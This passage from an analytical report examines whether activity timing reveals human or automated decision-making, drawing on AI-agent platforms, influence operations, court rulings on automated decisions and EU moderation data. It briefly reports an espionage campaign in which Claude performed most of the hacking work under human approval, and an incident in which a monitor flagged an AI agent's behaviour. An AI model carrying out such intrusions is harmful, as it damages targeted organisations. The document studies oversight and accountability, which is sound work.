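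They offer the hours of posting as evidence that most agents were autonomous. Posts were spread almost evenly over the day, with 26.9% falling between midnight and 8 a.m. Eastern time, compared with 33.3% for a perfectly even spread. But this pattern combines all agents, so owners in many time zones could produce it even if each slept eight hours a night, just as editors around the world flatten the daily activity curve of the Simple English Wikipedia.

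The main finding also complicates the contrast between agents acting alone and agents steered by people. Among agents with no public description, the resemblance remained for 33 of the 37 features. Luo and colleagues think that agents pick up their owners' interests and style through everyday use, including from conversations and files on the owner's computer. An owner can therefore influence what an agent writes unintentionally and without leaving any trace in its timing. Such an agent could still make delegated decisions, just as a loan approval is still delegated when a manager only set the threshold.

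### Agents that hire people

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, had better information to start from. They studied RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace where AI agents can pay people to do things such as make a delivery or follow an Instagram page. On 20 February 2026 they downloaded 303 job offers. Each offer carried an identifier that showed how its poster had connected to the site:

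- 204 offers came through the ordinary website.
- 52 came from software using an access key.
- 47 came through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside tools.

The site's server appears to assign these identifiers by login type, so a poster can't simply choose one. A separate field for the type of poster was much less useful, because it read "human" for 300 of the 303 offers, including all 99 that came from software.

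Besides the identifiers, Mehta and Deshkumar looked for three other signs of automation: offers that arrived in bursts, the same template in offers from different accounts, and instructions to send results to an address where a program could collect them. They count bursts as evidence of a program, whereas Li's method would count them as evidence of a person because bursts raise the CoV.

When these signs agree, it is more likely that software posted the offer, but they don't show that an AI agent decided to hire someone. A person can use an access key or supervise an agent that connects through the protocol. The signs can also miss automated offers, because a program that operates an ordinary web browser would look like a human visitor. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore treat 99 as a minimum for automated offers and don't estimate how many came from agents acting alone. They could not rule out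 a human operator even for an account called "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant, that had offered people parts of a larger task.

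## What happens when many people or programs act under one name?

The tests described so far assume that one person or program runs an account, but an organization's record usually combines the work of many. The imaginary benefits agency posts every ruling under its own name, so the rulings at 10:14 and 10:16 may come from different officials. If so, the gap between them is weak evidence of how either official works.

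### Why merged timing looks random

Mathematicians call the merging of several streams of events superposition. Under the Palm–Khintchine theorem, the timing of the merged stream approaches memoryless timing as the number of streams grows while their total rate stays about the same. The theorem requires the streams to be independent of one another. Each stream must have been running for a long time before observation begins, and the intervals between its events must be drawn independently from one distribution. Each must also be sparse, meaning it supplies a tiny share of the events and will probably do nothing in any given short period.

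It makes no difference whether the individual streams are regular or bursty, because after one clerk publishes a ruling, the next ruling almost certainly comes from another clerk, whose timing doesn't depend on the first clerk's. According to *Poisson process approximation*, a related theorem by Grigelionis requires only that the streams be independent and sparse.

Two hypothetical agencies each publish an average of 100 rulings an hour. One employs 100 clerks, who each publish a ruling every twenty minutes during an eight-hour shift and nothing for the other sixteen hours. Their shifts start at random times of day. The other agency runs 100 programs, which each publish exactly once an hour, at a minute and second chosen at random when someone first switched the program on.

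| | 100 clerks | 100 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Burstiness (B) of one clerk or program | 0.52 | −1 |
| B of the merged stream within any hour | about 0 | about 0 |
| Standard deviation of the hourly totals | about 14 | 0 |

Chance would shift the merged B slightly, but it would mostly stay within 0.15 of zero at either agency. In Li's scheme for Moltbook, both agencies would fall near the border between "unclear" and "human-influenced", even though one has no people.

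The last row of the table shows that merging hides the difference only in the short run. Every program publishes once an hour, so the hourly total is always exactly 100. With memoryless timing, the total would typically differ from 100 by about ten. The clerks' totals vary slightly more than that, because the number of clerks on duty varies. *Theory of input spike auto- and cross-correlations* (2007), a study of the electrical pulses of nerve cells, makes the general point that the sum of many independent streams keeps the same pattern of correlation over time as the individual streams, so it is not, in general, memoryless.

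An analyst could therefore look for hourly or daily totals that are too even. The chi-square test of minutes would also detect these programs, because each one publishes at the same minute of every hour. With one-minute bins, a single day of their rulings would score about 1,400 on average, compared with 59 for random timing. But a manager who sets a quota of 100 rulings an hour would also produce even totals, and software that settles claims on arrival would produce totals as uneven as the arrivals.

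### When merging does not hide the pattern

The result fails if the streams are not sparse. Suppose each of the 100 clerks saves up a day's 24 rulings and uploads them all within a few seconds. Each ruling is then usually followed by another from the same clerk. Even if the clerks upload at unrelated times, B over a full day is about 0.74.

The result also fails if the streams share a cause. One scheduler might control all 100 programs. If it releases a ruling every 36 seconds, B is −1, and if it releases 100 rulings at once on the hour, B is close to 1. A shared trigger can also make people publish in bursts. When a computer system comes back after an outage, every clerk who was waiting may publish within the same few minutes.

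Weaker connections between streams have less effect on their combined timing. *Poisson process approximation for dependent superposition of point processes* (Chen and Xia, 2011) gives limits on the error of the Poisson approximation when each stream depends only on some of the others. A few clerks who wait for the same doctor's reports should therefore have little effect on the timing of a large agency's activity.

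A value of B near zero is therefore poor evidence about whether people or programs produced an organization's record. Values far from zero are more informative, but mainly about how the organization coordinates or releases its work.

### Daily cycles can add up or cancel

The clerks in the example start work at random times, which real clerks rarely do. If all 100 work from nine to five, they publish 300 rulings an hour during the day and none at night. B is still about 0 within a working hour, but it is about 0.94 over several full days. Merging their work preserves any rhythm they all share, such as nights and weekends off, and makes it easier to see. An analyst may need weeks of data to find the daily cycle of an account that posts five times a day, but only a few days of data for an agency that publishes thousands of rulings a day.

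Daily cycles can cancel if staff work in different time zones. Suppose that a site's activity at hour t is 1 + a cos(2πt/24), where a is between 0 and 1 and measures the strength of the daily rhythm. An organization has three equal sites, eight hours apart. Eight hours is a third of a day, or 120 degrees of the cycle. Writing θ for 2πt/24, the total is:

3 + a [cos θ + cos(θ − 120°) + cos(θ + 120°)]

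The last two cosines add up to 2 cos θ cos 120°, which is −cos θ. This cancels the first cosine, so the total is 3 at every hour, however strong the rhythm at each site. Night shifts and overseas offices are common reasons for round-the-clock activity, so a flat daily curve does not by itself indicate software.

The cancellation is exact only under these conditions. If one site is twice as large as each of the others, the total is 4 + a cos θ, so the rhythm is a quarter of its original size relative to the average. Lunch breaks can also show up in the total. If every site goes quiet for an hour at noon local time, the total dips three times a day, eight hours apart.

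Sites in different time zones cover each other's nights much better than their weekends. If each site closes for the whole of Saturday and Sunday in local time, all three are closed together for 32 hours, so an outsider would see steady activity for most of the working week and a long silence at the weekend. The closures would overlap less if the sites were in countries with different weekends, and weekend shifts could remove the silence altogether.

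### People who leave machine-like traces

Detectors such as DeBot and RTbust look for bots among accounts that act together, but people working under central direction also act together. South Korea's intelligence service ran a covert campaign on Twitter during the 2012 presidential election. Court proceedings later made public a list of the accounts involved, which gave researchers unusually good ground truth. Keller, Schoch and colleagues found in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (2020) that traces of coordination distinguished these accounts from regular users better than the individual characteristics that bot detectors typically use.

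In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (2022), the same team, Schoch, Keller and colleagues, looked for such traces in 46 campaigns, including the South Korean one and those that Twitter had exposed by February 2021. In astroturfing, people working for a political campaign pose as ordinary citizens acting on their own. The researchers linked two accounts if both posted the same message within a minute of each other, or if both retweeted the same messages within a minute of each other at least ten times.

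In the larger campaigns, this method caught 74% of the accounts on average. In a Russian campaign aimed at the United States, it caught more than 80% and wrongly flagged about 1% of American users who posted about as often. A genuine German pro-vaccination campaign showed no more of this coordination than random groups of users, even though its participants openly cooperated.

Schoch and colleagues attribute the synchrony to the incentives of the people posting. An employee paid to pretend enthusiasm has little reason to write something original for each account. It is easier to paste the same message several times, or to use a program that posts from several accounts at once. A person may therefore have written the message and decided to send it, even if a simple tool produced the synchrony.

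A large share of the campaigns' tweets also appeared during the working day, while regular users were more active in the evening. Activity fell on Saturday and Sunday in campaigns from countries with a Christian cultural background, and on Friday in campaigns from Muslim-majority countries such as Iran. Schoch and colleagues warn that many genuine accounts are also busiest during business hours, so they rely on synchrony to detect campaigns.

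Twitter may have found these campaigns by looking for similar coordination, which would make the method look better than it is. The South Korean accounts provide a check on this, because their names came from intelligence agents' laptops. A more important limitation for distinguishing people from software is that the researchers did not sort the accounts into people and bots, so the 74% measures how well they detected accounts that belonged to a campaign.

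Meta described similar working days in a large Chinese influence operation that it removed in 2023, which included 7,704 Facebook accounts. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Meta found that separate groups of accounts followed "a clear shift pattern", with breaks for lunch and supper in Beijing time, and thought that each group might have shared an office. The operators worked in different parts of China but appeared to receive their content and internet access centrally (The Washington Times, 2023). Meta's description suggests that people working in offices ran the accounts, although an outsider who saw the accounts post the same material might suspect a single program.

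Posting hours can also expose a false location. Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) describes accounts that posed as local people in countries including Afghanistan, Iraq and Kazakhstan but posted mainly during business hours on the US East Coast. Meta linked the network to people associated with the US military, but doesn't say that it based this link on the hours.

### Office hours with software doing the work

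An organization can keep human working hours while software does most of its work, as a hacking operation in September 2025 showed. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organizations.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the group behind the campaign mostly worked from nine to six, did not work at weekends, and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. CyberScoop treats these details as circumstantial. They helped to identify the group, but Klein also pointed to infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with earlier Chinese operations, and to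 targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security.

Anthropic estimates that, despite these hours, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At its busiest, it sent several requests a second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours looking for a weakness in a target's systems, preparing an attack and carrying it out, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. In another, it spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on review.

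The group's daily activity curve resembled that of an ordinary office, while its request rate pointed to software, as Anthropic concluded. Neither measurement showed how the group made its decisions. People chose the targets and had to approve the start of an attack, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. The need to wait for these approvals may explain why the software ran during office hours. Nobody outside the group knows how carefully the operators considered each approval, so some may have been nominal.

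This evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which could see the group's requests because they passed through its service. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticized Anthropic's report for leaving little room for outside validation. An inspector who could see only an organization's published actions would have much less evidence.

OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about a group that kept similar hours. It banned the group's ChatGPT accounts, which probably originated in China and were active during mainland Chinese business hours. The group used ChatGPT to help edit code and write sales pitches for tools that monitor social media. OpenAI judged from the volume and variety of the requests that people were typing them by hand, whereas the other group had handed most of its work to software.

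### Synchrony, holidays and change over time

An outsider can still learn something about an organization by comparing the timing of its activity across branches, between holidays and ordinary days, and between past and present.

A shared publication system could make supposedly independent regional offices publish at the same moment, but it would not give their rulings the same unusual wording. If both the timing and the wording repeatedly match, the offices may be using the same software to write rulings, or an official at headquarters may be sending them the same text. Offices that publish at different times may still share software, because one program could serve ten offices and answer each claim when it arrives.

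Holidays can reveal a daily cycle that is otherwise canceled out across time zones. Suppose a national holiday closes only the site whose activity follows 1 + a cos θ. The other two then add up to 2 − a cos θ, so output falls by a third and a daily cycle appears. If the benefits agency had three such offices, its usual 720 rulings a day would fall to 480. With memoryless timing, daily totals would typically vary by only about 27, so the drop would be easy to see.

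A drop on a holiday suggests that some part of the process still depends on people, but it doesn't show which part. It could be the decision, a brief approval as in the hacking operation, or the claimants, who may file fewer claims that day. A program could also cause the drop if someone gave it a list of holidays. If there is no drop, the agency can publish without its usual staff, but it may have holiday shifts or a queue of rulings that officials made earlier.

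An organization's activity can be compared with its own past instead of with that of Twitter users or Wikipedia editors, whose habits may be quite different. Suppose an agency's officials publish 5,040 rulings a week, all from Monday to Friday. Software then takes over a fifth of the cases and publishes its rulings evenly throughout the week. About 144 rulings would now appear every Sunday, where there used to be none. An outsider could notice this change and roughly date it, even though people still decide four fifths of the cases.

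The date would help an inspector decide which contracts, staffing records or software purchases to examine. It would not identify the cause, since a new Sunday shift could produce the same 144 rulings. Software that published only during office hours would produce no such change. An analyst who compares each month only with the previous one could also easily miss a gradual handover. Comparing each month with a fixed early period would make it easier to find, but only if the agency published timestamps before it began to automate.

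## Can publication times reveal how a decision was made?

Most of the tests described so far use publication times. A tweet usually appears soon after a person or program chooses to post it, but an official ruling can appear weeks after the decision.

### Five moments in a decision

A claim at the imaginary benefits agency can pass through five moments:

1. The claim arrives.
2. A person or a program opens the file.
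3. That person or program reaches a judgement.
4. Someone with authority approves the judgement.
5. The agency publishes the outcome.

Outsiders usually see the fifth moment. They sometimes know the first, because claimants remember when they filed or because the ruling gives the date of receipt. The signature may also be dated, though often without an hour. The second and third moments matter most for judging whether a person weighed the case, and they normally appear only in the agency's internal logs, if anywhere. No system would record the moment of decision if an official made up her mind on the train home.

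The latency, or the time from arrival to publication, is therefore a sum of four parts:

latency = wait before opening + time on the file + wait for approval + wait for publication

An outsider who knows the first and last moments knows only the total, not the time on the file.

Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which the company disclosed the timing of some of the steps. An automated monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Someone who knew only the start and end times could not tell that a person had looked at the problem so early.

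### Three offices

Suppose that the same claim arrives at three offices at 20:00 on a Tuesday. All three are open from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | People decide by day and publish at once | Software decides on arrival, and a clerk releases the results by day | People decide by day, and a program publishes at 02:00 |
| File opened | Wednesday 10:00 | Tuesday 20:00 | Wednesday 10:00 |
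| Judgement | Wednesday 10:40 | Tuesday 20:00, two seconds later | Wednesday 10:40 |
| Approval | Wednesday 10:45 | None, or the clerk's click | Wednesday 10:45 |
| Publication | Wednesday 10:45 | Wednesday 10:45 | Thursday 02:00 |

Offices A and B publish at the same minute during office hours, although an official at Office A spent forty minutes on the claim and nobody at Office B considered it. Office C publishes in the middle of the night and looks automated, although its official did the same work as the one at Office A. Anyone who treated office hours as a sign of human decisions would wrongly conclude that a person decided the claim at Office B and that nobody did at Office C.

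A longer record would not help an outsider tell the first two offices apart. If the clerk at Office B releases results at the pace at which officials at Office A finish theirs, both records will have the same quiet nights, lunch breaks, holidays and bursts. Statisticians call this an identification problem, in which two explanations predict exactly the same observations. More data reduces the effect of chance, so a million rulings would show Office B's publication pattern very precisely. But people deciding by day would produce the same pattern, so the timing of every ruling has a likelihood ratio of 1. A longer record would have helped with Moltbook accounts that had posted only five times, because it would have made the measurement better.

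Office C's program has nothing to publish at 02:00 on Sunday or Monday, because no official worked the day before. The gap is only weak evidence of weekday staff, since software that settles claims as they arrive would leave the same gap if someone had set the publishing program to run five nights a week.

To learn more, an outsider needs either a different kind of observation or a reliable assumption about how the office publishes. For example, a law enforced by auditors might require agencies to publish every ruling within a minute of its approval. Publication times would then match approval times to within a minute, and Office C's method would be illegal. Office B could still comply by counting the clerk's click as the approval.

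### What arrival times add

If people decide the claims during working hours, the time to a decision should depend on the hour and day of arrival. A weekday office that opens at 9:00 cannot decide a claim that arrives on Friday at 18:00 until Monday at 9:00, 63 hours later. A claim that arrives on Saturday at noon must wait at least 45 hours, while one that arrives on Tuesday at 10:00 need not wait.

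The next table gives the shortest possible latency for two arrival times, ignoring any backlog and the time spent on the file. It adds two offices where software decides on arrival, without a clerk.

| Who decides, and how the office publishes | Arrives Tuesday 10:00 | Arrives Friday 18:00 |
|---|---|---|
| People by day, at once (Office A) | 0 hours | 63 hours |
| Software on arrival, through a clerk by day (Office B) | 0 hours | 63 hours |
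| People by day, at 02:00 (Office C) | 16 hours | 80 hours |
| Software on arrival, at once | 0 hours | 0 hours |
| Software on arrival, at 02:00 every night | 16 hours | 8 hours |

Arrival times can prevent a false conclusion that software decides Office C's claims. Office C publishes at the same hour as the last office in the table, but a claim that arrives on Friday evening appears on Tuesday at the earliest, whereas software would have had the result ready for Saturday's batch. Offices A and B remain indistinguishable. The clerk at Office B goes home on Friday and the results wait until Monday, so the delay again depends on when the claim arrived. This can happen without anyone at Office B intending to deceive. An office that did want to deceive outsiders could have its software copy the delays from the years when people decided the claims.

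Publication times that don't follow office hours reveal something about how rulings were decided only when the delay between claim and ruling is short. Suppose an agency publishes every ruling exactly seven days after the claim arrived. Software might have decided them all in seconds, or officials might have decided them on weekdays and left them in a queue until the seventh day. But suppose a claim arrives on Friday evening and the ruling is published at 03:00 on Saturday. If the timestamps are right, that one ruling is enough to show that the weekday staff did not decide the claim after it arrived, because they had no working hours in between. An outsider would still need staffing records to rule out a weekend shift, an office abroad, or an official who works from home at night.

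Backlogs make the dependence harder to detect but don't remove it. If each new claim waits behind fifteen working days of other claims, one that arrives on Friday at 18:00 still takes 63 hours longer than one that arrives on Monday at 9:00, but both take around three weeks. If latencies typically vary by ten days for other reasons, an analyst would need roughly 120 claims of each kind for the difference to reach twice its standard error, and more if claims from the same week tend to be fast or slow together. More data can solve this problem, unlike the one with Offices A and B.

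People who file on Friday evening may also have different claims from those who file on Tuesday morning. For instance, they are more likely to have jobs, and their files may take longer to assess. An association of claimants could avoid this problem by asking its members to file at randomly chosen times and pooling the results. The claims would be genuine, so members would not have to deceive the agency.

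### How the law defines an automated decision

Whether an institution decides "without humans" depends on how much human involvement counts as a human decision. European courts have had to settle this in lawsuits.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorized by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. A benefits agency could therefore lawfully let software decide claims if a national statute allowed it and protected the claimants. An agreement to limit delegation might use the article's definition without its exceptions.

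Given the word "solely", putting a person at the end of the process looks like an easy defence. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited this defence in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely consumers are to repay loans. A lender had turned a woman down after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

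The judges held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, provided the lender "draws strongly" on it. They relied on a German court's finding that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. They reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would risk circumvention of Article 22. The applicant would also have nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

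This ruling moves the legally relevant decision from the fourth of the five moments to the third. A bank employee may sign the refusal on Thursday at 11:00, but the decision that matters under Article 22 took place when a computer produced the score, perhaps days earlier, so the time of the signature doesn't show when that decision was made. A Verfassungsblog commentary (2023) points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks use the scores. Applying the same reasoning to the benefits agency would mean counting how often the final rulings differ from the software's recommendations, which requires no timestamps.

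A high rate of agreement is still ambiguous, because an official who studies every file will also agree with the software nearly every time if it is accurate and most claims are simple. The reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling also may not fully apply to an agency that runs its own software. That case concerned one company that produced a score and another that acted on it, and the judges stressed the gap in protection that arises when three parties are involved.

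### Two employees in Kraków

In the Netherlands, drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud challenged the quality of human involvement in those decisions. Uber said that software only produced a warning, that a specialized team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before the company deactivated an account. According to the law firm De Clercq, the district court accepted this explanation and found that there had been "meaningful human intervention".

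The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, reports that Uber had not shown the work of its team in Kraków to be much more than a symbolic act. The judges had seen no examples or figures of cases in which the team contacted a driver after an initial block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement by the organization that brought the case in support of the drivers, also quotes the court as saying that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had.

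The two courts considered the same arrangement, but the first accepted the company's description of it and the second wanted proof. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that EU guidelines require human involvement to be more than symbolic. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A junior employee who isn't allowed to overrule the software doesn't meet this standard, even after reading the whole file.

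Metikoš also criticizes the appeal rulings for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. In many cases a person makes the final decision but an algorithm has a crucial role, and the people affected would have no right to learn how the algorithm works. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, a company gains by showing that a person took part, because it then has less to disclose. Metikoš wrote before the SCHUFA ruling, which brings some of these mixed cases back within Article 22.

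In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber almost €825 million over automated deactivations. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by CNIL, the French regulator, which cooperated in the case. The finding covered temporary blocks for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings. The question was therefore simpler than in the 2023 ruling, where people had at least some part in the process.

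Even the simpler question of whether people were involved is in dispute. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber will appeal and says that it never automated permanent deactivations. The conduct dates from 2018 to 2022 and the regulator could investigate Uber's own records, yet the two sides still disagree. Outsiders with only a list of deactivation times would be far less able to settle the question.

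The drivers could not have used arrival times either. A fraud case "arrives" when the software raises a warning, which the driver does not see. Drivers learned of only the last of the five moments, when they received a message that they could no longer work.

### Why nominal approval passes a timing test

The benefits agency's officials might approve the software's results without reading them, like the bank employee who approves every applicant above a threshold. They would still work office hours, so claims filed on Friday evening would wait until Monday, and output would drop if an official fell ill. A timing test would correctly show that people approve the rulings, since a person clicks the button each time.

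These approvals would probably fail the legal standards. Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, the software's result determines the outcome. Under the reasoning in the Uber case, the agency would have to show that its officials' role is more than symbolic, meaning that they know enough to disagree, are allowed to, and sometimes do. None of these facts affects when the officials click to approve.

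Timing evidence can still refute a specific claim about human involvement. If a company says that two employees investigate every warning, but its records show that it blocked an account one second after a warning, its description of that case is false. A company can avoid this contradiction by waiting before it acts. An employee who leaves a warning open for ten minutes while reading the news produces the same record as one who spends ten minutes investigating it.

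Timing is most conclusive where the automation is already obvious. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of a claim against Uber that no court had yet decided, argues that the company also breaks Article 22 by automatically setting drivers' pay and offering them rides. If a system offers a driver a ride within a second or two of a passenger's request, it is clear without a statistical test that no employee chose the driver. The harder issue is whether one offer affects a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. On pay, the appeal court had considered the cumulative effect in 2023, and Worker Info Exchange quotes the court's view that Uber's pricing consists of successive decisions that together determine what drivers can earn.

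### Getting evidence from inside

The GDPR requires organizations to demonstrate that they follow its principles on handling personal data. In the Uber appeal, the lack of evidence about the Kraków team counted against the company. But when an outsider relies on publication times, any doubt about what happened inside the organization works in its favour. An agreement on delegation could follow the legal approach and require institutions to show that people make their decisions, so that states would not have to prove the opposite from a distance.

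Institutions could show how they made a decision partly by keeping better records. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an organization record each consequential decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who challenged the proposal, and who decided. They warn against logging a challenge afterwards, since the record would then show only that somebody had objected, not that the objection could have changed anything. The order of the timestamps therefore matters more than the time of day. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge the most informative figure. If people approved decisions only nominally, that number would be close to zero. But the organization writes these records itself, so an independent supervisor would have to check that nobody had added the challenges later or invented them.

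Pistillo and colleagues suggest a more direct test for AI companies. An evaluator would insert flawed proposals among those that AI agents submit for human approval, then measure how many of them the reviewers reject. American airport security uses a similar method, projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such tests probably make reviewers look better than they are, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

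At the benefits agency, an inspector could insert fifty draft rulings that contradict the medical evidence in the file. If the officials approved forty-eight of them, that would be good evidence that their approval was a formality, even if every approval came during office hours and after a plausible delay. If they caught most of the errors, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might read every file carefully or they might have heard that the inspector was coming.

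## What do records of time-stamped decisions show?

An inspector needs access to an agency to plant false rulings, so outsiders have to rely on the records that institutions publish. One of the largest public collections of dated decisions comes from online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to file a "statement of reasons" whenever they remove a post, reduce its visibility or suspend an account. The European Commission has published these statements in the DSA Transparency Database since September 2023. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) report in *Automated Transparency* that the database held 2.8 billion records by January 2024.

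In each statement, the platform declares whether software detected the content and whether the decision to act on it was fully, partially or not automated. The statement also gives the dates of the content, the decision and the filing. An analyst can therefore compare the delay before each decision with the platform's declaration of how automated it was, which was not possible in the studies of Moltbook and Pump.fun because they had no such labels.

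### Dates without hours

The sample record in the European Commission's *API and Schema* gives 8 August 2023 as the date of both the content and the decision, with no hour for either. A decision made two seconds after a post and one made twenty hours after it may both show a delay of zero days. If posts appeared evenly around the clock and a platform always took six hours to act, three quarters of its decisions would show no delay. The database therefore can't show whether a platform makes decisions at night, at even intervals or faster than a person could.

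Time-stamped decisions can show that an organization does less at weekends. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million statements about moderation decisions that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. LinkedIn made markedly fewer decisions at weekends, and its decisions usually peaked in midweek. The researchers suggest that fewer moderators work at weekends and that LinkedIn's users, who mostly visit the site for professional reasons, post less then. Posting dates could help to separate these explanations. If having fewer moderators at work causes the dip, posts from Saturday should wait longer for a decision than posts from Tuesday.

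### Does software decide faster?

Trujillo and colleagues' figures show how declared automation and delay varied between platforms.

| Platform | Automation declared in the database | Time from posting to decision |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 92% detected and decided by software alone | 89% on the same day |
| X | None | 100% on the same day |
| LinkedIn | 64% detected by software, decided by people | 90% within a week |
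| Facebook | 99% detected by software, decided partly by software | 72% within a week |
| YouTube | 28% detected and decided by software alone | 71% after more than 30 days |
| Pinterest | 98% detected without software, decided partly by software | 71% after more than 30 days |

TikTok and Pinterest fit the expectation that software acts sooner than people. Kaushal and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ten days of records from November 2023, which also covered shopping sites and app stores. Platforms that found violations automatically tended to be faster than those that found them manually, though YouTube was an exception.

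YouTube is an exception. It made only about 12% of its decisions within two weeks of the content being posted, but it declared 28% of all its decisions fully automated. At least 16% were therefore both fully automated and made more than two weeks after posting. Most of YouTube's statements concerned advertisements, and software can easily apply a new rule to an old advertisement. Many of Wikipedia's bots similarly work through old pages, which makes them slow to revert edits.

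The delay in the database also doesn't measure how long a case waited for a decision, because the three dates don't include the day the platform first noticed the problem. If a post stands for a year before anyone reports it, and a moderator then removes it within a minute, the delay appears as a year. For a suspended account, the first date may be the day its owner registered.

Comparing one platform with another also mixes the effect of automation with every other difference between them. In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023) used a statistical model of 156 million statements to estimate how the odds of a "fully automated" label changed with the delay, holding constant the platform, the month, the type of content, the reason for the decision and the method of detection. A delay one standard deviation longer multiplied the odds by 0.761, which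 would lower the share of decisions with the label from the overall 60.7% to about 54%. Detection by software, by contrast, multiplied the odds by 32.

Delay therefore predicts the label only weakly, and perhaps only at TikTok. Trujillo and colleagues object that TikTok supplied more than 60% of the data, so the model largely describes TikTok's reporting. A platform that gives all its decisions the same label, as X did, adds nothing to a comparison within platforms.

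The averages can mislead too. For content posted after the database opened, Kaushal and colleagues found a mean of 3.9 days from posting to decision and another 9.6 days from decision to filing. For older content, the mean time from posting to decision was 458 days. The researchers suggest that platforms may have sped up, partly to prepare for the new law. But their records end on 28 November, so they include content posted after 25 September only if the platform made and filed its decision within 64 days. Because this leaves out slower decisions on newer content, the gap would exist even if no platform had become faster.

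### Why the labels are weak ground truth

Platforms also have to publish periodic transparency reports about their moderation, and Trujillo and colleagues compared these with the database. X reported taking 36.5% of its actions on content and 74.3% of its actions on accounts by automated means, but it had marked every statement in the database as free of automation. TikTok reported that 45% of its content removals, excluding advertisements, were automated, while the figure from its statements was 95%, though the two periods only partly overlapped. Facebook and Instagram reported that software had removed 94% and 98% of the content they took down, but neither marked any decision in the database as fully automated.

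Part of the disagreement may be about what "partially automated" means. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says that human reviewers check how accurate its systems are, which may be why it used that term for its decisions. Trujillo and colleagues object that nobody takes part in the individual action. If they are right, these are delegated decisions, like the bank's loans under a preset threshold.

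The inconsistencies remained after the Commission standardized the transparency reports from July 2025 and adjusted the database to match. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million statements from the second half of that year. Facebook and Instagram still declared no fully automated decisions. Pinterest labelled 99% of its decisions partially automated, while its own report described very high levels of full automation. X labelled nearly all of its decisions non-automated, although it appeared to make them almost instantly.

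X's apparent speed may not be evidence that its labels are false, because X supplied the dates as well as the labels. In the first 100 days it filed about 466,400 statements, all with a delay of zero days. If X had taken just one minute over each decision, and posts had appeared evenly around the clock, about 320 of those decisions would have fallen on the next date. X may have entered the same date in both date fields. If so, the dates don't measure its speed, and the case against its labels has to rest on its transparency report.

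The number of decisions can be stronger evidence that a label is doubtful. YouTube's statements for 5 October 2023 cover about 732,400 decisions, compared with 112,800 on a typical day. Almost all of them disabled advertisements, and YouTube labelled them as non-automated, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. A moderator who judged one advertisement a minute would judge 480 in eight hours, so the extra decisions alone would have required about 1,300 moderators. Perhaps one employee decided that a whole class of advertisements broke the rules, and a program then disabled them. YouTube might call that a human decision, even though nobody would have reviewed most of the advertisements individually.

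In the second half of 2025, the median delay between a decision and its filing in the European Commission's database was 30.9 days at X and 17.6 days at TikTok, although the Commission says the database lets people follow decisions "in almost real-time". LinkedIn and Snapchat usually filed on the same day, while X filed nothing on 52 days. The delays and missing days come from how the companies send records to the Commission, not from pauses in moderation.

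The European Commission constantly monitors the quality of the data and runs consistency checks, according to its *General FAQ*. Such checks can catch a missing field or an impossible date, but they can't show whether a moderator looked at a post. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which tests what various decision records preserve, finds that a statement of reasons doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the decision. It does not call this a defect, because the database has to leave out personal data. Outsiders therefore have no case file to check a platform's account of who decided.

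### Do hard cases take longer?

Records that show how long each decision took would allow a more specific test than speed alone, because people generally take longer over hard choices than easy ones. Chess websites record the time spent on every move, and a chess program can estimate how much a player would gain by thinking further. Russek and colleagues (2022), in *Time spent thinking in online chess reflects the value of computation*, found that players spent longer on positions where further thought would gain them more.

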